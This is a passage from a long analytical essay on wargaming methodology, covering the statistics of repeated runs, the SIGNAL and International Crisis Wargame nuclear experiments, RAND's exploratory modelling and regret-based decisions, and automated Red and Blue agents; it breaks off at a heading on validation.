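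Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the rules are right, in which case China wins 5 percent of the time, and a 20 percent chance that they are badly wrong and China would win 60 percent of the time. The overall chance of a Chinese victory is then 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 16 percent. A thousand runs under these rules would still produce a Chinese victory about 5 percent of the time, and the narrow margin of error would make that figure look reliable. The same would be true of thousands of runs played by language models.

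Rules differ greatly between serious games. In Assassin's Mace, a game used in American war colleges, an F-35 and its Chinese counterpart, the J-20, each have a 50 percent chance of destroying the other when they attack. Cancian and colleagues thought this far too high, because in most wars fewer than 1 percent of aircraft were lost per flight. However many times people played each game, the results would reflect that game's own assumption.

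The larger results may differ too. According to public accounts, classified American games give China a much better chance of taking Taiwan. Cancian and colleagues suggest several reasons, including umpires who rely on judgement, games that cover only the first few days of the war, and designers who deliberately make China strong to expose American weaknesses. Outsiders cannot check these explanations. But if two families of games usually produce different winners, another hundred runs of either one will not show which is right. This supports Sabin's preference for putting the effort into a different game, at least once there have been enough runs to identify flukes.

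### When players choose how far to escalate

*Lights Out?* (Cancian and Heginbotham, 2025) reports a second CSIS series, 26 games about a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, and concludes that any blockade creates pressures to escalate that are "difficult to contain". *Report Launch* (CSIS, 2025), the transcript of a public event, explains the design. In most runs, the organizers fixed in advance how violently China would enforce the blockade and how forcefully Taiwan and the United States would respond. A run covered 20 weeks, and for each week a model calculated how many ships got through and how much electricity Taiwan could produce. In one run where the United States escorted convoys, electricity production fell to 35 percent of its peacetime level and later recovered, but more than a hundred merchant ships were lost.

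In the other five runs, the players chose how far to escalate. Overt Defense's *What If China Blockaded of Taiwan?* (2025) reports that two of these became full-scale wars, although teams on both sides were mostly reluctant to escalate. In other runs, the teams limited the violence.

Free play partly addresses the problem of missing weights. The level of violence is set in advance in the fixed runs but results from play in the free runs, so the free runs provide some evidence of how likely each level is once a blockade has begun. In the invasion game, the CSIS team had chosen not to let players or dice settle political questions, such as whether a neutral country joins the war, because they wanted to control which conditions they examined.

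Two wars in five runs is still very little evidence. If the runs were independent, the usual 95 percent interval for the underlying rate would run from about 5 to 85 percent. The rate would also apply to real governments only if the players escalated about as readily as leaders in Beijing and Washington would. Every game must assume some starting point, and these games assumed the blockade. They support the claim that reluctant players can end up in a major war, which is useful to know even without a percentage.

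Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, said at the CSIS event that people spend too much time on how likely a blockade or an invasion is, because the likelihood depends on world events at the time. But a government with a limited budget needs those odds to decide what to buy, just as the health minister does when choosing between smallpox and influenza. The invasion games led CSIS to recommend long-range anti-ship missiles above all other purchases, while the blockade games led it to emphasize merchant ships, gas tankers and Taiwan's energy supply. Jennifer Kavanagh, an analyst at the think tank Defense Priorities, said at the same event that the weapons Taiwan has been urged to buy against an invasion are not the ones it would need in a blockade.

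### Agreement between different games

One possible response to the problem of shared rules is to pool many different games. Rubel describes a large military organization that collected findings from games across the armed services and gave more weight to those that appeared more often. He thinks the idea could work in principle, but that this version had serious defects.

The organization mainly recorded what senior experts said about the games, rather than the players' decisions and their results, and the same experts tended to attend game after game. Suppose eight of ten reports warn of a shortage of tanker aircraft, but all eight warnings came from one retired general who attended all eight games. He may be right, but the eight reports together provide almost no more evidence than a single conversation with him would have.

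Two games can produce the same result for unrelated reasons. Rubel imagines two games in which several littoral combat ships, a class of small American warship, are sunk. The designers of the first game wanted to find out how well the ships would survive near a coast, so the umpires paid close attention to the ships' defenses. The second game was about how headquarters handle reports, and the umpires sank ships to give the headquarters something to report. Someone who counted the losses in both games would conclude that the ships were vulnerable, although the second game provided no evidence of it.

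Rubel proposes instead combining what different games reveal and ignoring how often each finding comes up. If one game exposes confusion over who controls air support and another exposes a shortage of the right bombs, planners have learned about two problems. This is sound advice for games with different purposes, but it is too strict for games designed to be analyzed together. If three teams wrote their own rules for the same invasion, recruited different players and still found that the result depended on bases in Japan, their agreement would be evidence, because an error in one set of rules would be less likely to appear in the other two. That evidence would be weaker if all three had taken their missile data from the same source.

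## Controlled experiments with wargames

A mistake in a game's rules affects every run, so playing more runs won't remove it. But a mistake that affects two versions of a game equally cancels out when researchers measure the difference between them. Suppose a game makes players much too willing to use nuclear weapons. Players use nuclear weapons in 50 percent of runs when they have a new missile and in 40 percent when they don't, whereas real leaders would use them in 15 and 5 percent of such crises. Both of the game's percentages are far too high, but the missile adds ten percentage points both in the game and in real crises.

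Those ten points are a treatment effect, the difference in outcomes between games with and without one deliberately changed feature. The 40 and 50 percent are base rates, meaning how often the outcome occurs. A controlled experiment can measure a treatment effect well even when its base rates are useless as forecasts, but not if whatever makes the base rates wrong also changes how players respond to the feature. For example, players who regard nuclear weapons as ordinary may not care about a missile that would tempt a leader who regards them with horror.

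### Control groups and random assignment

Goldblum and Reddie illustrate the method by asking whether hypersonic weapons make the world less stable. Researchers would run the same crisis many times with the weapons (the treatment group) and many times without them (the control group), then compare how often players launched a nuclear first strike.

The researchers also have to assign players to versions at random. If players could choose, aggressive people might prefer the version with the new weapon, and the researchers would mistake the effect of their aggression for the effect of the weapon. Random assignment can still put more of the aggressive players in one group by chance, but large imbalances become less likely as the number of games grows.

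Some experiments randomize less strictly. *People escalate against a competitor labelled human and hold back against one labelled an optimising machine* (2026) describes an online experiment that ran each treatment in its own session. The sessions had identical advertisements and pay, and participants could not see their treatment before they joined. Running treatments in separate sessions is common in experimental economics, but if one session attracted different kinds of people, that difference could be mistaken for an effect of the label.

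Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL*, add that an experimental game must be repeatable, must record what players do, and must not push them toward the answer the researchers expect. The team avoids umpires partly to keep from influencing players in this way.

### SIGNAL

SIGNAL, short for Strategic Interaction Game between Nuclear Armed Lands, is the largest published experiment of this kind. Researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, and US national laboratories built it to study "tailored" nuclear weapons, which have special effects such as a low explosive yield or an electromagnetic pulse that disables equipment. Strategists disagree about whether such weapons make nuclear war more likely, because leaders would find them easier to use, or less likely, because threats to use them are more believable.

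Three players run the invented countries of Green, Purple and Orange on a map of hexagons. They score points by building infrastructure, controlling resources and keeping their home territory, and each player's score depends on how the other two do. In each of five rounds, players first mark places where they might act and lay cards face down. The back of each card shows whether it is nuclear, conventional or for construction, but not which weapon it is. Players can bargain, threaten and bluff before taking turns to act. Software applies fixed rules. An online game takes about an hour.

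In every game, only Green and Purple have nuclear weapons. In the control games, all of these are high-yield weapons that permanently destroy six hexagons each. In the treatment games, Green and Purple also have a low-yield weapon that destroys one hexagon and a pulse weapon that disables infrastructure for a round. Players rarely used the pulse weapon, so the experiment mostly tests the effect of the low-yield weapon.

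Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, analyzed 425 games, 209 without tailored weapons and 216 with them. They used logistic regression, which estimates the logarithm of the odds of an event. The odds are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If p is the chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon during a game, and T is 1 in games with tailored weapons and 0 in the others, their result is

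log(p / (1 − p)) = 0.981 + 0.021 · T

Without tailored weapons, the odds are e^0.981, or 2.67, so p is 2.67 / 3.67, or 72.7 percent. With them, the odds are e^1.002, or 2.72, and p is 73.1 percent. These figures correspond to 152 of the 209 control games and 158 of the 216 treatment games.

The coefficient of 0.021 has a standard error of 0.218, a measure of how much the estimate would vary by chance if the researchers repeated the experiment. The usual 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from −0.406 to 0.448. At those limits, tailored weapons could have multiplied the odds of nuclear use by as little as 0.67 or as much as 1.57, which is roughly a decrease of eight percentage points or an increase of nine. So the games provide no evidence that tailored weapons affect nuclear use, but they don't rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

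The data include records of 1,275 players but only 425 independent games, because three players share each game and react to each other. Reddie and Goldblum also ran the regression on the 850 players who had nuclear weapons. It gave the same coefficient of 0.021 with a smaller standard error of 0.154. The smaller error is not a sign of better evidence, because it apparently comes from counting each game's outcome twice.

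Players knew which round was the last, and they could attack in it without fear of retaliation. When Reddie and Goldblum left that round out, nuclear use fell to 61 percent without tailored weapons and 66 percent with them. Tailored weapons might lead players to use nuclear weapons earlier without making them more likely to use them by the end of the game. Preliminary findings in Reinhardt, Lakkaraju and Armenta (2023), *Experimental Wargaming at Sandia National Laboratories*, support this, since games that involved conflict generally escalated faster when players had tailored weapons. But the gap between 61 and 66 percent could easily be due to chance. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap of that size, researchers would need about 1,500 games in each group, or seven times as many as Reddie and Goldblum had.

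### The survey that disagreed

Reddie and Goldblum put the same question to 208 people in a survey experiment. Respondents advised a leader in a scenario where an adversary planned a military base nearby, an unidentified attacker launched a cyberattack, and a nuclear threat followed. Roughly half the respondents had only high-yield weapons while the rest also had tailored ones, and this time the difference between the two groups was large.

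| Measure | Without tailored weapons | With tailored weapons | Odds multiplied by (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGNAL, whole game | 73% | 73% | 1.02 (0.67 to 1.57) |
| SIGNAL, last round left out | 61% | 66% | 1.24 (0.83 to 1.84) |
| Survey, any nuclear recommendation | 33% | 64% | 3.7 (2.1 to 6.6) |
| Survey, nuclear use ranked first | 9% | 15% | 1.9 (0.8 to 4.6) |

Chance does not explain the disagreement between the game and the survey, because their coefficients (0.021 and 1.316) are about 3.5 standard errors apart. If tailored weapons had multiplied the odds of nuclear use in SIGNAL by 3.7, as they did in the survey, players would have used nuclear weapons in about 91 percent of the treatment games.

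The survey probably exaggerates the effect. Respondents could recommend as many policies as they liked, and those with tailored weapons apparently had three nuclear options rather than one, so someone who ticked options freely would be more likely to tick a nuclear one. When Reddie and Goldblum counted only respondents who ranked nuclear use first, the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Survey respondents also faced no retaliation, whereas a SIGNAL player who used a nuclear weapon had to pay for it and could lose territory in return.

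Reddie and Goldblum conclude that the game and survey together offer "limited support" for the view that tailored weapons make nuclear use more likely. In a later article on the art and science of wargaming, they write that, using SIGNAL, they "eventually found some support" for this view. This overstates the game's support for the theory, because the statistically significant support came from the survey. Reinhardt and colleagues, who worked on the same project, report no statistically significant difference in nuclear use within SIGNAL. They suggest that having nuclear weapons at all may matter more than having a particular kind.

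### Why 73 percent is not a forecast

SIGNAL provides no basis for claiming that nuclear powers in conflict have a 73 percent chance of using nuclear weapons. According to Letchford and colleagues, a nuclear attack in the game costs about as much as other military actions. The designers imposed no norm against it because a built-in penalty could have biased the behavior they wanted to study. Some players ignored the stated goals and used nuclear weapons at random. The players also had no real cities or relatives at risk. Leaving out the last round lowers the control group's rate of nuclear use by 12 percentage points, which shows how much the base rate depends on details unrelated to real crises.

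The comparison between groups is more reliable, because both groups played with all of these features. But the missing norm may also have affected the comparison. One of the main arguments against low-yield weapons is that they would weaken the moral taboo on nuclear use by killing fewer civilians. In a game where players start with no taboo, there is little for the weapons to weaken. SIGNAL is a better test of another argument, that leaders will overreact because they cannot tell in advance whether an attack is low-yield or high-yield. Opponents in the game can see that a card is nuclear but not which weapon it is. The lack of a difference between groups is therefore stronger evidence against the argument about confusion than against the argument about the taboo.

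Even with a perfectly measured treatment effect, an analyst needs the real-world base rate and the probability of the scenario itself to estimate how likely an outcome is. For example, if a weapon multiplies the odds of nuclear use by 1.5, it raises a 1 percent chance to about 1.5 percent, but a 50 percent chance to 60 percent. This limitation also applies to games between language models, such as the 21 simulated nuclear crises in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026).

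### The International Crisis Wargame

SIGNAL's players made quick decisions alone. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used teams and long discussions to study what happens when a country can hack the systems its rival uses to control nuclear weapons. Many scholars expected that a country afraid of losing control of its weapons would be tempted to use them first.

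In the International Crisis Wargame, teams of four to six people played the cabinet of "Our State". In the first scenario, a neighbor called "Other State" took over a disputed region. In the second, it invaded and prepared its nuclear forces. Each team wrote a plan, choosing from sixteen kinds of action, and its members then answered surveys. Teams faced no live opponent, and nobody adjudicated their plans. Every team got the same second scenario, whatever it had done in the first, so the researchers could compare how teams responded to identical situations.

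Schneider and colleagues varied whether a team had an "exploit", a way to cut off Other State's ability to launch nuclear attacks, and whether it learned that Other State had such an exploit against it. They randomly assigned teams to the four combinations, which let them separate the effect of having an exploit from the effect of fearing one. No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. The shares of teams that used them in the second were as follows.

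| | Team has an exploit | Team has no exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Team's own systems are vulnerable | 11% | 0% |
| Team's own systems are secure | 21% | 0% |

Although 580 people played in 115 teams, only about 9 percent of the teams in the second scenario used nuclear weapons, so these percentages depend on nine or ten teams. If nine teams used them and the exploit made no difference, the chance that all nine had an exploit would be about 1 in 500, assuming that half of all teams had one. That is good evidence that the exploit mattered. The difference between 21 and 11 percent is much weaker evidence that vulnerability held teams back, because it amounts to something like six teams against three, and nine tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about half the time.

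The surveys and plans help answer that second question. In the second scenario, 48 percent of players whose teams had a vulnerability but no exploit said the vulnerability made them more restrained with nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their weapons would work. No team cited fear of hacking in its plan as its reason for a nuclear attack. However, some vulnerable teams planned to let lower-ranking commanders launch, or to automate the launch, so that hackers could not stop a retaliation. These plans could make an accidental nuclear war more likely, and a researcher who counted only nuclear attacks would have missed them.

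Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in the exploit was the greater danger. More than 80 percent of teams with an exploit used it in the second scenario, often alongside plans to destroy Other State's nuclear forces by other means. It is harder to show that these teams were too confident, because the briefing said the exploit had a "high probability of success" and nobody adjudicated the plans to determine whether it worked. The best evidence for overconfidence is that a little over 30 percent of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway. But every team had received a sheet saying whether it had an exploit, which may have given them the idea.

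The researchers deliberately made the exploit more powerful than a real one would probably be, so that if even this version had no effect, they could say that hacking hardly mattered. It did have an effect, so the result supports a claim only about very effective exploits, and weaker ones might change much less.

Schneider and colleagues call the game "quasi-experimental". They assigned teams to conditions at random, but held the sessions at places as different as the Naval War College, Stanford University and an alumni event in Argentina, with whoever was there. *Wargaming as a Methodology* (Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer, 2021), an earlier article on the game's design, treats how experimental a game is as a matter of degree. Varied players make the results noisier, but make it less likely that a finding holds only for, say, American students.

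The contrast with SIGNAL also shows how much base rates depend on design. Players used nuclear weapons in 73 percent of SIGNAL games but in only 9 percent of these games, even though their second scenario was set on the brink of nuclear war. Discussion may be part of the reason. One player reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive for pushing to use nuclear arsenal".

### The designer's trilemma

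Both games' designers gave something up to get a clean comparison. *Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023) describes this choice as a trilemma among analytical utility (how well a game isolates the answer to a question), contextual realism (how closely it resembles the world) and engagement (how much players care what happens). Designers can improve any of the three, but doing so usually weakens the others somewhat.

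Realism interferes with analysis because players bring in what they know about real countries. When SIGNAL's designers tested early maps, people treated a large nation at the top as Russia and the region to its west as Europe, although nothing on the map identified them that way. The designers redrew the map to prevent this. Abstraction doesn't fully solve the problem. In the International Crisis Wargame, 59 percent of players still had a real country in mind.

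Realism can also bore players. A player who has to choose rations and uniforms for thousands of soldiers will pay less attention to whether to start a war. Engaging games are harder to analyze because they give players many options, and the more options there are, the more games researchers need to distinguish a pattern from chance.

Reddie and colleagues place the International Crisis Wargame close to analytical utility. Its teams are comparable because they face no live opponent, but their choices have no consequences, so players may care less. Some evidence suggests that they cared enough to pay attention. In a virtual session of the game, 97.5 percent of participants correctly answered questions about the scenario, compared with 73 percent of people who received the same material as a survey.

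### What control removes

Critics think experimental wargames give up too much in exchange for control. David Banks complains that experimental standards strip out what makes wargaming distinctive, and his complaint has some merit here. A SIGNAL player cannot invent a weapon that isn't on a card. In the International Crisis Wargame, no Red team can misread a gesture of goodwill, and Schelling played games mainly because they allowed such misreadings.

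Others object to the choice of players. Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues proposed the experimental approach in *Science* in 2018, in *Next-generation wargames*. Oberholtzer, Doll and colleagues replied in the same journal in 2019, in *Applying wargames to real-world policies*, and questioned whether people outside the policy elite can stand in for decision-makers. The Hoover Institution likewise says that a good analytic game needs players whose expertise and background match those of real decision-makers. SIGNAL recruited many of its players through a university laboratory and Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

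Reddie and Goldblum reply that games with more educated or expert players had about the same rate of nuclear use as the others. This is relevant but incomplete, because few of their players could have been senior officials and the comparison covers only overall rates of nuclear use. An experimenter needs to know whether tailored weapons change experts' behavior as much as other people's. The two groups could use nuclear weapons equally often overall even if the new weapons made one bolder and the other more cautious.

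Fixed rules limit what players can do in a controlled game, but players can still do things the researchers didn't expect. SIGNAL's players negotiated promises not to use nuclear weapons first, extended nuclear protection to allies, and broke alliances, although no rule told them to. Teams in the International Crisis Wargame came up with automated retaliation as a response to hacking.

The designers of these games also don't want to abolish the traditional kind. Letchford and colleagues say that SIGNAL can't match a seminar game's contact with professional policymakers and isn't meant to. Reinhardt and colleagues propose using traditional games to find questions for experiments, then using the results in new traditional games. This resembles Perla's cycle of research, except that the test is another game. Researchers can use a controlled game to test whether a feature changes what players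 do, but not whether players resemble leaders.

Experimental control also depends little on computers. Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025) argue in *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* that more technology does not necessarily make a game more rigorous. The International Crisis Wargame supports their view, since most of its sessions needed little more than printed briefings and a form.

It is unclear how often a treatment effect persists when the format changes. Reddie (2024) says researchers are only beginning to understand such laboratory effects. SIGNAL also exists as a board game, which takes about four hours and lets players talk face to face. The three countries won about equally often online, but Orange, the country without nuclear weapons, won far more often on the board. Too few board games were played to tell whether the format caused the difference. Researchers could settle more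 of the dispute by testing the same weapon online, on a board and in a seminar with officials. If the difference between the treatment and control groups stayed about the same, the critics would have less reason to think that experimental control had removed something important.

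## Exploratory modelling: using games when probabilities are unknown

Neither repeated play nor a controlled experiment shows how likely the scenario is. In the Taiwan example, three analysts agreed on the result of every game, but their estimates of an invasion's chance of success still ranged from 13 to 46 percent. A government has to decide what to buy even if nobody can settle that disagreement.

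A group of researchers, most of them at RAND, think it can do so without anyone deciding which analyst is right. They use each run to work out what follows from one set of assumptions, and people learn from it mainly by comparing it with runs under other assumptions. They don't treat a run as a forecast or as a hypothesis to be tested.

### Two uses of a model

Steven Bankes of RAND distinguished two kinds of modelling in *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993). In consolidative modelling, researchers gather the known facts into a single package and use it as a stand-in for the real system. In exploratory modelling, they have to guess at the facts they lack, so they run many models with different guesses. Each model "reveals how the world would behave if the various guesses were correct", as Bankes put it in a passage quoted in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper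 and Bankes, 2003).

Consolidative models can work very well. Bankes (1992), in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, gives the example of simulated wind tunnels, which engineers can check against experiments. Nobody can check a model of a third world war this way. Bankes thinks that builders of unverifiable models often add detail instead, which makes a model look realistic without making it more accurate. He would rather treat the computer like a blackboard, as a place to work through a complicated argument and not as a reason to believe it.

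Bankes was writing about computer models, and his reasoning applies less well to wargames. A model's assumptions are all in its code, so an analyst can identify exactly which ones produced a result. The result of a wargame also depends on what the players believed, which they may never have said aloud.

### Eight cases and one game

Suppose a planner in Vilnius wants to know whether the German brigade in Lithuania would reach Marijampole before a Russian column did. The allies might see the column 12 hours before it arrives, or 48. The brigade might be free to move at once, or might have to wait 24 hours for approval from Berlin. The march might take 10 hours if the road is open, or 30 if it is mined. The brigade arrives in time if the wait and the march together take no longer than the warning. These three factors, with two possible values each, give eight cases.

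| Brigade | Hours needed | With 12 hours' warning | With 48 hours' warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at once, open road | 10 | In time | In time |
| Moves at once, mined road | 30 | Late | In time |
| Waits for Berlin, open road | 34 | Late | In time |
| Waits for Berlin, mined road | 54 | Late | Late |

Each game plays out only one of these cases. If the designers pick a short warning, a wait for Berlin and a mined road, the brigade arrives 42 hours late, and the players will probably blame Berlin. But a brigade that left at once on the same road would still have been 18 hours late. This second case is enough to refute the claim that Berlin's hesitation alone lost the city, and it illustrates Bankes's point that one plausible model can refute a mistaken common-sense argument.

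A person can work through eight cases by hand, but the CSIS invasion game had 25 variables, which produce too many combinations for that. A computer can simulate many more variables and steps than people can in their heads. Lempert and his co-authors cite research in which people's mental simulations usually contained no more than three key variables and six steps.

The wait is one more uncertainty for the planner in Vilnius, but the German government can choose it. If the government lets the brigade move at once, the brigade arrives in time in three of the four remaining cases instead of one, and moving at once is never worse than waiting. As long as the list of cases is complete, nobody needs probabilities to prefer a policy that does at least as well as the alternative in every case.

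### Choosing without odds

Lempert and colleagues use the term deep uncertainty for situations in which analysts do not know, or the people involved cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities, or the value of different outcomes. Analysts using their method, robust decision making, look for a policy that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures. They start with a proposed policy and use a computer to search for futures in which it fails. The argument for the policy gets stronger as the search continues without finding one.

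*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how a water agency in Southern California used the method to re-examine its 2005 plan. RAND ran the plan through 200 cases with different assumptions about the climate, costs and the agency's ability to carry the plan out. In nearly 120 of them, the plan cost at least 20 percent more than the agency's best estimate. The high costs came from a combination of at least 10 percent less rain and snow, at least a 3 percent drop in the share that soaked into the aquifers, and unexpectedly large effects of climate change on imported water. The number of expensive cases fell to about 30 if the agency kept the same early steps but checked every five years whether supply was falling behind demand, and adjusted the plan if it was. Some extra recycling and storage reduced the number to 25. The agency adopted that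 version without first having to forecast the climate.

Often no policy is best in every future. Analysts can then compare policies by their regret, an idea that Lempert and his co-authors take from the statistician L. J. Savage. The regret of a policy in some future is the difference between its result and the best result that any available policy would have achieved there. In terms of losses,

regret(policy, future) = loss(policy, future) − smallest loss any policy allows in that future.

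Suppose Taiwan can afford either anti-ship missiles or energy reserves. Games or models of each future give the following losses, in billions of dollars (the numbers are invented).

| Future | Loss with missiles | Loss with reserves | Regret of missiles | Regret of reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion | 40 | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Blockade | 70 | 30 | 40 | 0 |
| No attack | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The worst regret is 40 billion with missiles and 60 billion with reserves, so a government that wants to limit its worst regret buys missiles. It can make this choice without estimating how likely an invasion is.

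The weakness of this rule is that an invasion decides the matter even if it is a one-in-a-million event. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can be too sensitive to unlikely disasters. They don't apply it mechanically, and one of the questions they recommend is how far the assumed probabilities would have to move before the conclusion changed. Let p be the chance of an invasion, q the chance of a blockade and r the chance of no attack. The average regret is 40q + 5r with missiles and 60p with reserves, so missiles are better on average only if

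60p > 40q + 5r.

If a blockade is at least one and a half times as likely as an invasion, 40q is at least as large as 60p, so reserves are at least as good whatever the chance of peace. Officials who cannot agree on p or q might well agree on whether a blockade is that much more likely than an invasion.

### What players add to the calculation

Players can supply options and considerations that a model lacks, as they did in Davis's game in Seoul. Lempert and his co-authors think people are much better than computers at coming up with new possibilities and have practical knowledge that is hard to put into equations.

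In the brigade example, letting the brigade move at once was never worse than waiting. Suppose a group of former German officials plays the cabinet and refuses to allow it anyway. One of them explains that the column may be on an exercise and about to turn around, in which case a commander who blocks it could start a war. The model did not include the possibility that the column was harmless. Adding it doubles the number of cases to sixteen, and moving at once is no longer the best policy in every case. Another player suggests letting the brigade march immediately but stop outside the city until Berlin decides, an option missing from the model.

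A player in the Taiwan example might ask why the government can't split the money. If that policy lost 60, 45 and 7 billion dollars in the three futures, its worst regret would be 20 billion, half that of missiles.

The refusal in this imaginary game is little evidence that real ministers would refuse. But a single run can show that the model was incomplete if the players give one good reason for refusing. The reason matters more than the vote, because players also turn down good moves when they have misread the rules or don't want to look reckless in front of colleagues, and an analyst can't identify the cause from the vote alone. If the reason is worth taking seriously, the analyst then revises the model and runs all the cases again, as in Davis's model-game-model procedure.

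### RAND's automated wargames

RAND began trying to combine games and models in this way more than a decade before Bankes's article. In 1979 the Pentagon asked for a method of studying nuclear strategy with the richness of a wargame and the rigor of a model. Paul Davis directed the resulting program, the Rand Strategy Assessment Center. In *Rand's Experience in Applying Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Strategic-Level Military-Political War Gaming* (1984), Davis raises the familiar objection that a single human game might have gone differently with other players or umpires.

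RAND's answer was a game in which "any or all of the players can be automated" (Bennett and Davis, 1984, *The Role of Automated War Gaming in Strategic Analysis*). A program called the Red Agent replaced the Soviet team, and a Blue Agent replaced the American one. The Scenario Agent simulated other countries' decisions, and the Force Agent calculated the results of combat. People could still take any role, for instance playing Blue against the Red Agent.

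The first Red Agent described a crisis by its position on fifteen scales, such as the level of conflict. The designers had prescribed an action for a fairly small number of positions, and in a new crisis the program took the action prescribed for the nearest one. The designers also had to judge how much a step on each scale should count, and that judgement could change the program's action. Suppose a new crisis differs from stored case A by one step in violence and three in the number of countries involved, and from case B by three steps in violence and one in countries. Both cases are √10, or about 3.2, steps away. If a step in violence counts double, A is √13 (3.6) away and B is √37 (6.1). If A's action is to wait and B's is to attack, the program then waits, but it would attack if a step in countries counted double instead.

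Later versions followed written rules, which analysts could read and change. Experts disagreed about how Soviet leaders would behave, so the team kept several sets of rules. Davis and Winnefeld (1983), in *The Rand Strategy Assessment Center*, call the alternative Soviet leaderships Ivan 1, Ivan 2 and so on, and the American ones Sam 1, Sam 2 and so on. Each Ivan or Sam was a program that could look ahead by playing a smaller game with its own model of the opponent, and that model could be wrong. Two Ivans, two Sams and two possible models of the opponent on each side make sixteen combinations, and both sides' models are correct in only four of them. A game with human players follows one combination, and the observers may not know which.

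A study would normally begin with a scenario which assumed, say, that an ally had lent its bases. In RAND's system, rules determined the ally's decision, so an analyst who wanted to study a war in which those bases were available had to specify what would make the ally agree. Some of the team therefore called the system an "assumptions trap".

Davis (1989), in *Some Lessons Learned from Building Red Agents*, gives the best argument for the approach. When he varied the Soviet strategy for a war in central Europe, he found that the choice of strategy was critical to the analysis. Most combat simulations had left the enemy's strategy in their data files, where few people would think to question it. Davis still recommends "multiscenario analysis" in his 2022 chapter, *An Analysis-Centric View of Wargaming, Modeling, Simulation, and Analysis*. This method varies assumptions about how Red thinks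 along with the uncertainties of combat. Davis and Bracken (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for Wargaming and Modeling*, want newer AI to help players see how an adversary with mistaken impressions might understand a crisis.

Davis and Winnefeld admit that the programs could be no better than their rules, and say they share many of the sceptics' concerns. Experts supplied the rules, so the system could show what several theories of Soviet conduct implied, but not which theory was true. Language-model players don't need anyone to write such rules, but their tendencies are harder to inspect than written rules.

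### A logistics game run 1,000 times

Computing is now cheap enough for one designer to try something similar at home. Joseph Chretien, a retired US Army officer, designed *Sinews of War*, a board game in which armies need supplies to keep attacking. In *What Happened When I Ran My Sustainment Wargame 1,000 Times?* (2026), Chretien describes turning the game into a computer program with the help of generative AI and running 1,000 campaigns between two invented armies, one more aggressive and the other with sturdier supply lines. He says he wanted to find out whether his rules produced believable behavior, not to predict a real war.

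At first, the program measured the distance from a depot to a unit in a straight line, although trucks have to follow roads. If a unit was three spaces from its depot across a mountain ridge but nine by road, the program counted only three. Chretien also found "ghost trucks" and artificial stalemates. Each time, he traced the odd behavior to a rule, changed the rule and ran the campaigns again. He thinks he learned more from these errors than from the final win rates.

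That seems right, since exploratory modelling varies the assumptions, while repeating a game under the same rules varies only the luck. Chretien changed assumptions mostly between batches of runs, when he rewrote a rule. His method also depends on the designer noticing that something looks wrong. Trucks that drive through mountains are easy to spot once someone looks, but a rule that makes an army consume 20 percent too much food may produce believable campaigns.

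### Where judgements of likelihood come back

The main objection to exploratory modelling is that somebody chooses the cases. Lempert and colleagues make the same complaint about traditional scenario planning, which uses a few stories to represent the whole future. Replacing those stories with a million computed cases helps only if the cases differ in ways that matter. If they vary the weather and the number of ships but never the loyalty of an ally, they may miss the future that happens.

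Lempert and his co-authors regard a lack of variety as the greatest danger to their method, and advise analysts to include doubtful futures. The drawback is that a good policy can be rejected because it fails in a future that could never occur. They therefore suggest closely examining any case that turns out to be pivotal and removing it if it proves implausible. This is sensible, but calling a future too implausible to count is itself a rough judgement of likelihood, so the method still needs some such judgements, though far fewer than a forecast does.

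The rule's choice also depends on which policies are listed. Someone could add a third policy to the original missiles-or-reserves table, an enormous energy reserve that would cut the loss in a blockade to zero but raise the loss in an invasion to $150 billion. Its worst regret is $110 billion, so the rule rejects it. But adding it improves the best possible result in a blockade, which raises the regret of missiles there from $40 billion to $70 billion. The worst regret of ordinary reserves is still $60 billion, so the rule now selects them instead of missiles. An official who preferred ordinary reserves could therefore get them chosen by proposing a third policy that the rule would reject.

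Readers can mistake counts of cases for probabilities, as they can with the CSIS runs. The German brigade was in time in four of the eight cases, but its chance of being in time could be far from 50 percent. If the chance of a short warning is 90 percent, the chances of a wait for Berlin and of a mined road are each 80 percent, and all three are independent, the brigade is in time with probability 0.9 × (0.2 × 0.2) + 0.1 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.8), or about 7 percent. Similarly, the water agency's plan failed in nearly 60 percent of its cases, but this doesn't mean it had a 60 percent chance of failing.

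Some decisions depend on the probabilities no matter how analysts arrange the cases. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, and wanted to know whether renewal would save taxpayers money. Lempert, Popper and colleagues report that RAND varied 17 uncertain factors over thousands of runs and found that two mattered most, one of which was how much of the uninsured losses a future Congress would pay for after a large attack. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had assumed that Congress would pay nothing, and concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. RAND found that under almost any other assumption it would save them money. Congress renewed the guarantee.

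The other factor was the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses. RAND had to use some figure for this, so it started with an estimate from a company that sells risk forecasts to insurers, then tried higher and lower values. Members of Congress didn't have to trust the estimate, because they could see how wrong it would have to be before renewing the guarantee stopped saving money.

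## How wargames are validated and how their forecasts could be scored

RAND could show Congress how far off its estimate of a large terrorist attack would have to be to change the conclusion, but it could not measure the estimate's actual error. Measuring that error requires comparing a model with the real world. US defense rules require such comparisons for simulations, but wargames are much harder to check, and their designers have usually judged them by other standards.

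### Verification, validation and accreditation

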